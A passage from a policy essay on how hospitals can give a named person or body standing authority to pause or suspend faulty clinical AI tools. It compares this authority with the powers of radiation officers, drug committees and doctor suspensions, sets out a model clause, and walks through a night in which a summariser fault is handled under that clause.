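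| Laboratory director (42 CFR 493.1445) | The director | A test system that is not working properly | Enough qualified staff | None stated, but staff document corrections |
| Emergency suspension of a doctor (bylaws; 42 U.S.C. 11112(c)) | Medical executive committee | Imminent danger, or up to 14 days for an investigation | None stated; protection from damages | Notice and a hearing, then possibly a court |
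| Drug list (bylaws and charter) | Pharmacy and therapeutics committee, under a medical board | Concerns about safety, effectiveness or use | A coordinator at UCSF | Medical board; guidelines recommend an appeal process |
| Stop the line (Virginia Mason policy) | Any employee | Actual or possible harm to a patient | An executive who responds | Executives investigate; the board decides when to close an event |

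Only the rules for the radiation officer and the laboratory director expressly require the hospital to provide resources, and even those don't cover the cost of the work that replaces a suspended service. A hospital that copied the radiation officer's clause for AI would still need to decide who pays for extra nurses while the sepsis score is off.

### Where the comparison with AI tools holds

AI faults, like radiation hazards, are often local. A sepsis threshold that suits one hospital can be wrong for another, so someone who knows the hospital has to judge whether the model is working in its emergency department. Regulators and vendors cannot judge that from a distance.

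Hospitals may also have to act on a serious fault before anyone understands it. Under the law on doctors' privileges, a hospital can therefore suspend a doctor first and hold the hearing afterwards. The same order would suit an AI summariser that mixes up patients' drug lists. An analyst would turn it off, the vendor would look for the cause, and the departments that want it back would make their case the next day.

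In each field, some of the people closest to the activity have a reason to keep it going. An investigator wants to finish her study, and a department may depend on a busy surgeon's income. UCSF deals with this conflict by keeping the doctor who champions a drug out of the room while the committee discusses and votes on it. An AI committee could hear what a tool's sponsor knows, then have her leave before it discusses the tool and votes.

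It should be easier to justify suspending a tool than suspending a doctor. A suspension can ruin a doctor's career, which is a good reason to guarantee her a hearing. That reason doesn't apply to software, although its vendor may have rights under the contract. The patients the tool was helping and the staff who have to take over its work have the most to lose from a mistaken stop. Whoever reviews the stop should therefore hear from people on the wards as well as the vendor.

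### Where it breaks down

When a radiation officer closes a treatment room, the closure affects one service whose staff know which patients were due that day, whereas suspending a sepsis score affects every ward at once. Withdrawing a drug is a closer parallel because it also affects prescribers across the hospital, but they may be able to use another drug from the list. When an AI tool is suspended, staff often have to do more work themselves. Johns Hopkins's requirement to plan for enrolled participants would adapt well to AI tools as a requirement to have a fallback ready before the tool is turned off.

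Vendor control is a bigger difference. A vendor can alter a hosted model overnight, whereas tablets don't change once they are on the pharmacy shelf. An AI safety officer might order a stop that only the vendor could fully carry out. She might also be unable to check the vendor's repair, though the NRC's rule makes checking corrections part of a radiation safety officer's job.

Many AI faults are also invisible to the person at the bedside. The chemotherapy nurse knew which two tests were missing, but a nurse who gets a false sepsis alert sees something that happens several times a day even when the tool works normally. If she dismisses it, nobody else learns of it. *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, an interview study in Romania, similarly found that staff stopped when a label did not match a chart or a wristband did not match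 a patient, but the errors they prevented never entered the incident system.

Laboratories test their machines on samples whose correct results they know. A hospital could check its sepsis model in a similar way by running the same 50 stored patient records through it every morning. If the scores differed from the day before, an analyst would know that the software or its settings had changed. The test would miss a change in the patients, since the stored records stay the same.

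Some hospitals already use trends in harm figures to decide when to interrupt work. *Use of Safety Stand-Down Initiatives to Reduce Hospital Harm Events* describes how a hospital unit holds a "stand-down" after these figures worsen quickly or an unusual event occurs. The practice comes from industry and the military. In industry, staff pause routine work to discuss hazards, train or inspect equipment. A hospital could also switch off a suspect AI tool as part of a stand-down, but it would first need figures good enough to connect the harm to the tool.

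The legal basis for stopping AI is weaker as well. A hospital that took away its radiation officer's power to stop unsafe work would break a federal rule. Except where one of the few AI-specific duties to suspend applies, a hospital that gives someone authority to pause AI can usually withdraw it at its next policy review. Virginia Mason ran its system without a statute, but it had a chief executive who took part in disputes and a board that followed individual alerts. Less committed leaders could keep the same policy but stop answering the calls. The federal protection for people who suspend doctors also does not cover disputes with software vendors, so the person who stops a tool has to rely on the contract.

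### An AI formulary

The most developed proposal draws on the drug list. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) propose an "institutional AI formulary and oversight" in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES). A chief health AI officer would vet new models, manage existing ones and monitor their performance, which could include phasing out those that do badly. Other specialists would check how staff use the tools in daily care, as clinical pharmacists do with drugs on the wards.

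Another proposal is for hospitals to consider certifying clinicians for particular AI tools. A surgeon would train on a tool's known failures and limits as well as how to operate it. A hospital could withdraw the certification of a surgeon who misused the tool, but that would not help if the tool itself was faulty.

Hashimoto and colleagues argue that a hospital could breach its duty to provide safe equipment by failing to "de-implement" a poorly performing system. The hospital, which can turn the tool off, would then share the financial risk with the surgeon. They acknowledge in the white paper that there is little precedent for what courts might decide. The proposal also doesn't specify whether the AI officer may suspend a tool without consulting anyone, or who covers for her at night.

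*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026) proposes sorting the functions of medication AI by risk. Helping to compile a patient's drug list would count as lower risk, while starting a treatment, changing a dose or choosing an antibiotic would require pharmacists' explicit involvement. These categories would make it easier to stop only part of a tool. If an AI agent began suggesting wrong doses, the hospital could turn off that function and let the agent keep sending patients reminders, provided the vendor had built the functions with separate switches.

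A formulary controls drugs largely because they have to pass through the pharmacy. AI has no equivalent checkpoint, since a new summary feature can arrive in a record system update and a doctor can open a chatbot on her own phone. The newsletter AI Health Pulse credits the emergency physician Ömer Atli with calling such unregulated use a "shadow formulary". A hospital can take a tool off its list and block it on hospital computers, but not on a doctor's own phone.

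## How could a local body be given standing authority?

Some health systems now design an AI tool's kill switch before launch. In *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026), health IT leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, explain why.

A written grant of standing authority can settle who may switch off the tool, but it must also cover money and the staff who carry out the order.

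### What the grant has to settle

A hospital can give a local body standing authority through a board resolution, the medical staff bylaws or an ordinary policy. A policy is the quickest to write, but executives can also change it quickly. Bylaws are usually harder to amend, because the medical staff and the board both have to agree, but they mainly govern doctors and may not bind an IT analyst. A board resolution covers every department. The board could grant the authority by resolution and set out in a policy the details that change often, such as phone numbers and alert thresholds.

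The Australian state of Victoria leaves the choice of structure to each hospital. The Victorian Department of Health's *Governance Models for AI Solutions in Victorian Public Health Services* (2026) tells hospitals to authorise their AI committees to assess new tools, support their introduction and monitor them. The hospital decides whether to continue, modify or discontinue a tool, through its governance arrangements and the tool's executive or clinical owner. A hospital could follow this guidance and still have a committee that cannot stop a failing tool itself and has to ask the owner to do so.

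Whoever holds the power should be able to narrow a tool's use as well as suspend it, for example by turning off a faulty sepsis alert on the wards but keeping it in the emergency department. Retiring a tool can wait for a meeting, since it is rarely urgent and may end a contract, but if it is left to meetings it may never happen. Sudipto Srivastava, chief data and analytics officer at Montefiore Health System in New York, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems* that health care organisations are "really good at addition" and "really bad at subtraction". *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes approving important tools only for a set period, after which the hospital has to renew, restrict or withdraw the approval. The tool should not shut down automatically on the renewal date, because a useful sepsis alert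 could then disappear if somebody missed the deadline.

Hospitals can agree on warning signs beforehand, but they also have to state how much evidence someone needs before using the authority to stop a tool. If she had to prove harm, she could hardly ever act at night. But one ordinary error should not be enough. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* covers a meeting where Rob Allen, chief executive of Intermountain Health, described such an error. A summariser had read a nurse's note about housekeeping preparing a room and reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A nurse should report a mistake like that, but a single error should justify a stop only if it is as serious as including another patient's drugs in a summary.

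The analyst on call has to know in advance that the holder's order is enough to shut the tool down. A hospital could set a target of 30 minutes from order to shutdown and practise the shutdown every few months. For tools that a vendor hosts, Liu and Liu want contracts to give hospitals both the right and the technical means to pause them. Many hospitals now lack one or both.

A time limit on a stop protects patients who benefit from the tool. In the invented hospital with 40 sepsis patients a week, a needless stop causes 184*c* of harm a week, where *c* is the harm of one false alert. If the stop lasts only three days, the total harm is 79*c*. If the limit is too short, a faulty tool could come back into use on a Sunday before anyone has examined it. A 72-hour limit includes a working day except on some long weekends.

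The hospital also has to reserve money for the fallback. WellSpan Health, which runs nine hospitals in mainly rural and small communities, has an AI agent that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. If each call took a nurse five minutes, replacing the agent for one day would take about 390 hours, or 49 eight-hour shifts. WellSpan would be unlikely to staff all of those calls. It could postpone the ones about overdue care and have nurses make only the safety calls, which would require a much smaller reserve.

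A department that loses its tool should be able to appeal, but the tool should stay off during the appeal. Restarting the tool should also require more people to agree than stopping it. If the person with authority to stop the tool could also restart it alone, a department head would only have to persuade one colleague.

At least one person with the authority to pause a tool should have had no part in buying or building it. Mount Sinai in New York has an independent assurance laboratory that tests higher-risk tools and monitors them in use, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. The laboratory makes recommendations to the governance team, but the article does not mention any power to stop a tool. The laboratory's staff would be good candidates for pause authority because they see the performance data and do not have to please any department.

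Executives can gradually regain control of even a well-written power. A chief executive might phone the holder and ask her to wait until morning before pausing the tool, or give her job to someone more agreeable at the next reorganisation. The board can make this harder by reserving the right to remove her and asking for a quarterly list of pauses, refused requests and attempts to reverse a decision.

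The same list should show which pauses turned out to be unnecessary, because whoever holds the authority can be too cautious. Daniel Barchi, chief information officer of CommonSpirit, worries about excessive caution. His dashboard of 260 active AI tools also displays the number 120, which is how many people died in North American hospital car parks and garages last year. The number reminds staff that hospitals face other risks, but a board cannot use it to judge whether a particular pause was wise.

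### How long a monthly committee takes

If a committee meets every *L* days and a fault is equally likely to begin at any time, the average wait for the next meeting is *L*/2 days. For a monthly committee, that is about 15 days. In the invented hospital, the faulty sepsis tool would raise about 400 false alerts in that time, compared with about one if somebody on call could stop it within an hour.

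Real committees take longer than the 15-day average. If members need papers a week ahead, a fault that begins after the deadline has to wait for the following meeting, and the average rises to 22 days. Skipping one meeting a year, without that deadline, raises the average from 15 days to 17.5, because a fault is more likely to begin in the long gap than in any other. These averages don't include the time staff take to notice the fault.

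The American Hospital Association advises hospitals to have their oversight bodies meet often enough to keep up with AI. More frequent meetings help, but they take up a lot of members' time. CommonSpirit's data and governance committee has 25 members. If a committee of that size met for an hour and a half every week, its members would spend a total of 1,950 hours a year in meetings, and a fault would still go unreviewed for three and a half days on average.

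Software can shorten the wait before someone or something acts on a faulty model. Joseph (2025), in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI*, describes a routine that compares a model's accuracy and input data with a baseline every day or every week. If a safety measure passes its limit, the routine returns the model to an earlier version or puts it into silent mode without waiting for a person. A daily check cuts the average wait to 12 hours, provided the fault affects something the routine measures. The limits for a sepsis alert would need to be set carefully, because otherwise an ordinary bad week could silence it. Joseph reports no case in which the routine withdrew a model.

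### Four designs

The simplest design gives a named clinical owner the authority to stop the tool. Joseph describes a model that predicts how many more days a patient will stay in hospital. Nurses and case managers use it to plan discharges. The governance plan appointed clinical owners with authority to stop using the model if it behaved abnormally or raised safety concerns. Such an owner knows the work and can act without calling a meeting.

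Joseph devotes one sentence to the owner's power to stop the model and does not report that anyone used it. The setting is also unclear, since Joseph describes both a 48-hospital system and a pilot in four units of a single hospital. The pilot would have been a mild test of this power, because the hospital's AI council had judged the direct risk to patients low, given that staff made the discharge decisions themselves. The owner's loyalty to her superiors is a bigger problem. The chief operating officer and the chief nursing officer had backed the model to shorten stays, so stopping it would have meant interrupting their project. Joseph also wants a governance committee to be able to suspend tools, but does not settle what happens if the owner and the committee disagree.

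The surgeons' white paper on an AI formulary proposes a chief AI officer, who could act across departments. Inova Health in Virginia already has a chief data and AI officer, Jon McManus, though TechTarget does not specify whether he may stop a tool. It reports that Inova runs about 70 AI features and adds 12 or more a month, so Inova could have more than 210 in a year if it retired none. One person could not know them all well. An officer who works 40 hours a week is also absent for 76% of the week, and a fault might appear at any hour. If the hospital judges the officer by how much AI it adopts, the officer also has a reason to keep tools running.

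In the third design, a committee holds the power and a delegate on call uses it between meetings. Research review boards at Johns Hopkins already work this way. Neither Nebraska's policy nor Michigan's charter provides for such a delegate on AI. Without one, a committee the size of CommonSpirit's might have to contact 13 members overnight to get a majority.

CommonSpirit's committee shows that a large body can turn down AI tools. It has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, and it dropped an AI scribe vendor during contract talks because the vendor could not meet its requirements on patient data. Those decisions could wait for a meeting, though.

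Montefiore kept its first governance body small so that it could decide quickly, but it stalled when the people concerned with clinical care and those concerned with financial returns disagreed. Montefiore then had everyone meet together. A delegate avoids part of this problem because her decision is temporary, and the argument about money can happen while the tool is off. She may still hesitate if she expects the full committee to overrule her.

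A central office with its own budget is the most powerful of the four. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance* (2026), a chapter of the open book *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, proposes a steering committee that holds a central AI budget and keeps a register of every tool. The committee can terminate a poorly performing tool without the agreement of the department that uses it. It reports to the executives every quarter and to the board every year. If a tool's measured performance falls below a set limit, the committee gets an automatic warning before the next scheduled review.

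Under this design, the body that wants a tool stopped would also control the money. But the chapter's list of what the budget can pay for includes feasibility work, silent running and pilots, but not nurses to replace a sepsis alert. Its chart of responsibilities makes the committee's chair accountable for retiring a tool but has no entry for suspending one. The chart assigns declaring an AI safety incident to the chief information security officer, who may be easy to reach at night but is not the obvious person to judge a sepsis score. The committee would also often be judging tools it had chosen and paid for.

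Staffing is also demanding. The chapter proposes specialists to oversee deployed tools and estimates that each can support 10 to 15 tools. If each feature counted as a tool, Inova would need five to seven specialists for its current 70 features and 15 to 22 a year later.

| Design | Described by | A fault at two in the morning | Money for the fallback | Main weakness | Use on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
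| Clinical owner | Joseph | Fast if the owner is on duty | Not stated | Loyal to the project | One pilot; no stop reported |
| Chief AI officer | Surgeons' white paper | Depends on who covers for her | Not stated | One person, many tools | The post exists at Inova; stop power not stated |
| Committee with a delegate on call | Modelled on research review boards | Fast | Has to be added | The committee may overrule her | None reported |
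| Central office | *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance* | Automatic warning, but no named person who may suspend | Central budget, but not stated for staff | Judges its own purchases | Proposed |

A hospital can let the clinical owner and an independent delegate each stop a tool without the other's agreement. An owner who is loyal to a dangerous tool then cannot keep it running if the delegate objects. However, this will also lead to more unnecessary stops, because the more cautious of the two decides.

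### Hospitals with few staff

A small hospital may have nobody to spare for any of these posts. Victoria's guidance allows small and rural hospitals to share AI oversight within a regional network or with a larger partner. Liu and Liu suggest that a clinic use its existing safety lead and patient advisory group, and that regional networks share experts, contract templates and an independent body to hear disputes.

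Night cover could be shared in the same way. If six hospitals each trained one manager, each manager would be on call one week in six. She would not know the other five hospitals' wards, but she would not need to know them to judge a fault as clear as mixed-up drug lists. For a sepsis alert, she would have to rely on the nurse in charge. Under the Victorian guidance, each hospital has to approve the costs of its own tools, so the manager might be able to stop another hospital's tool but not pay for the extra nurse. The hospitals would have to approve an emergency sum beforehand.

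### A voice for patients

Patients bear the consequences when a tool is faulty or is stopped needlessly, but they usually have no say in whether it is used or stopped. Under Victoria's guidance, hospitals should include consumers' views in AI oversight, either on the committee or through an advisory route. They should also include Aboriginal representation where a tool uses Aboriginal data or may affect Aboriginal communities.

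Liu and Liu go further and would match patients' influence to what is at stake. For a minor tool that a patient can easily avoid, patient representatives would give advice and receive a reasoned reply. For a more consequential tool, they would help set the conditions of use and the triggers for review. For tools that have a high impact or that patients cannot avoid, the representatives would have a formally delegated power to demand reconsideration or to pause the tool. They would hold this power together, so one patient could not veto a service that others share.

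Patient representatives are badly placed to detect a fault in a sepsis model, and a hospital cannot expect them to be on call at night. They can contribute more when the hospital sets the triggers. Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for one early warning, and that cannot be determined from accuracy figures. Liu and Liu call such a choice an "unclaimed decision" when nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying it to the public. A patient who once had sepsis and a patient who waited an hour for pain relief while nurses answered alerts might set the threshold differently, and the hospital should hear from both.

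If managers choose the representatives, they may prefer people who rarely object. Liu and Liu want hospitals to publish whom they consulted and whom they left out, and to pay participants where possible. They concede that participation can delay useful tools and wear people out, and that their framework has not yet been tested.

One compromise is to give patients a seat on the panel that decides whether to restart a tool, and to let their advisory group call a review of any tool. Liu and Liu say that, at minimum, a named body outside the deploying team should be able to trigger a review of a consequential tool, and a patient group could be that body.

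### Reviewing the failure afterwards

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss complications and deaths and aim to learn from them without blaming anyone. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts this practice to AI. A review begins with a report from a clinician, an audit or a monitoring system. Staff then fill in a standard form and save the evidence, including the tool's version, its input and output, and any logs. A group of clinicians, safety staff and informatics specialists reconstructs what happened and assigns a remedy, with a named owner and a deadline.

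The group classifies each case by its trigger, the mechanism of the failure, the effect on care and the corrective action. In one hypothetical case, a doctor asks a language model about refilling methotrexate for a woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The drug is normally taken once a week for this disease, and daily doses can be fatal. Her old records omit the schedule and her pill bottle says "daily". The model recommends a daily refill. The trigger is the incomplete medication history, and the mechanism is that the model relied on an incorrect outside source. The corrective actions include a fixed rule that checks how often methotrexate is due and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills. A hospital could adopt these and keep using the model for other drugs, so this kind of review can replace a full shutdown with a narrower restriction.

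Mui and colleagues want the reviewers to be independent of the people who develop AI or deal with its vendors. The reviewers would report to the hospital's safety or quality committee and have explicit authority to assign corrective actions, including restricting a tool's use. The framework is a way to learn from failures and does not replace an emergency stop.

The evidence for it is thin. Two clinicians classified five constructed cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. Their initials match those of two of the paper's four authors, so the agreement is weak evidence of how consistently outsiders would classify cases. Reviews also depend on somebody recognising that AI was involved. A nurse who misses sepsis because no alert appeared may never think to report the software.

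Before it restarts a tool, the hospital needs only to find the cause of the fault and test the repair, which may take days. It can finish the review later, because wider questions, such as why nobody caught the fault before launch, can take weeks.

### A model clause

The following clause combines a clinical owner with an on-call delegate. The "duty safety officer" is an existing night manager or patient safety manager with extra training.

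1. The board authorises the duty safety officer to narrow or suspend any clinical AI tool for all users, at any hour, without another person's consent. A tool's clinical owner has the same power over that tool.
2. Either may act on reasonable suspicion that the tool is exposing patients to more harm than the hospital has accepted. One output that contains another patient's data is enough.
3. The analyst on call carries out the order within 30 minutes and confirms that the outputs have stopped.
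4. The officer may spend up to a fixed sum from a reserve on the fallback.
5. A pause lasts up to 72 hours unless the review panel extends it. The officer may lift it earlier if a check shows that the tool was working normally. If the panel does not meet in time, the pause continues and the chair of the board's quality committee convenes the panel within 24 hours.
6. The panel consists of a doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist, an informatics specialist and a patient representative. None of them may have bought, built or sponsored the tool.
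7. Any department may appeal to the panel. The tool stays paused in the meantime.
8. Unless the officer has lifted the pause under paragraph 5, the panel decides by majority when and how the tool returns, after seeing the cause and the test results in writing.
9. The officer reports every pause, refused request and attempted reversal to the board each quarter. Only the board may remove the officer from this role, and nobody may punish a member of staff for requesting or ordering a pause in good faith.

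The sum in paragraph 4 depends on the tools. Three extra nurses around the clock for 72 hours is 216 nurse-hours, which would cost about $13,000 at an assumed $60 an hour. Paragraph 5 is open to dispute because a tool stays off under it if the panel fails to meet. For a sepsis alert that saves lives, a hospital might prefer the opposite default and have the alert switched back on in the emergency department.

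Nobody appears to have tested this combination in a hospital. There are already committees that reject tools before launch and teams that monitor them afterwards, and other fields, such as research, have an on-call stop. The clinical owner's power has existed in one AI pilot, with no reported use. The 72-hour limit, the reserve for AI stops, the patient's vote on restarts and the patients' power to pause are only proposals. Nobody seems to have compared harm to patients in hospitals with and without standing authority over AI.

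### One night under the clause

Suppose the vendor of a record summariser installs an update at 11 p.m. on a Thursday. At 2.10 a.m. a nurse on a surgical ward reads in a summary that her patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner that is not on his drug chart. She saves a copy of the summary and phones the duty safety officer. Jeff Gautney, chief information officer of Rush in Chicago, says that hospitals need front-line staff to notice and report this kind of fault.

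Under paragraph 2, one case is enough to suspend the tool, so the officer does not have to find out how common the error is. At 2.20 she orders the analyst on call to suspend it, without asking the head of hospital medicine, who sponsored the tool. The analyst withdraws access for all users and logs in with a test account at 2.45 to confirm that the summaries are gone. Summaries that some doctors copied into their notes remain there, so the officer messages every ward to disregard any summary made since 11 p.m. and to use the drug charts.

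By 3.30 a.m. the analyst has found in the access log that staff opened 40 summaries after the update. The officer uses the reserve to call in a pharmacist. Checking the patients' drugs takes four hours, at six minutes a patient. By 8 a.m. the pharmacist has found three more mixed-up lists and one order for warfarin that a doctor wrote because of a summary. The doctor cancels the order before the patient receives a dose.

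Duties to report the incident outside the hospital vary. The Victorian Department of Health's *Roles, Responsibilities and Escalation Pathways for AI in Victorian Public Health Services* (2026) requires hospitals there to notify a state team of significant IT incidents within the hour. They do not have to report a patient safety event that caused no serious harm. A Victorian hospital might therefore have to report this incident as an IT failure but not as a patient safety event.

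On Friday morning the doctors read the full notes, and the ward rounds run late. The vendor finds the cause by noon. The update matched drugs to a bed number, so a summary could include the drugs of whoever had used the bed before. The head of hospital medicine appeals, asking for the tool back for patients whose beds had been empty for weeks before they arrived. The request is sensible, but the panel meets at 3 p.m. and keeps the tool off because nobody has yet shown that the bed number is the only fault.

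The vendor delivers a repair on Saturday. That night the analyst runs it on 3,000 stored records and compares each drug in the summaries with the patient's own chart. He finds no mix-ups, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. But if staff open 300 summaries a day, a rate just under that limit would produce a mixed-up list every three or four days.

The panel meets by phone at 4 p.m. on Sunday, nearly 62 hours after the order to stop. The pharmacist wants the automatic comparison to keep running after the restart, so that the software blocks any summary containing a drug that is not on the patient's chart. The patient representative asks the hospital to tell the people whose drugs appeared in someone else's record. The panel agrees to both and votes to return the summariser to two wards on Monday morning. The other wards will get it back on Thursday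 if the comparison has found nothing by then.
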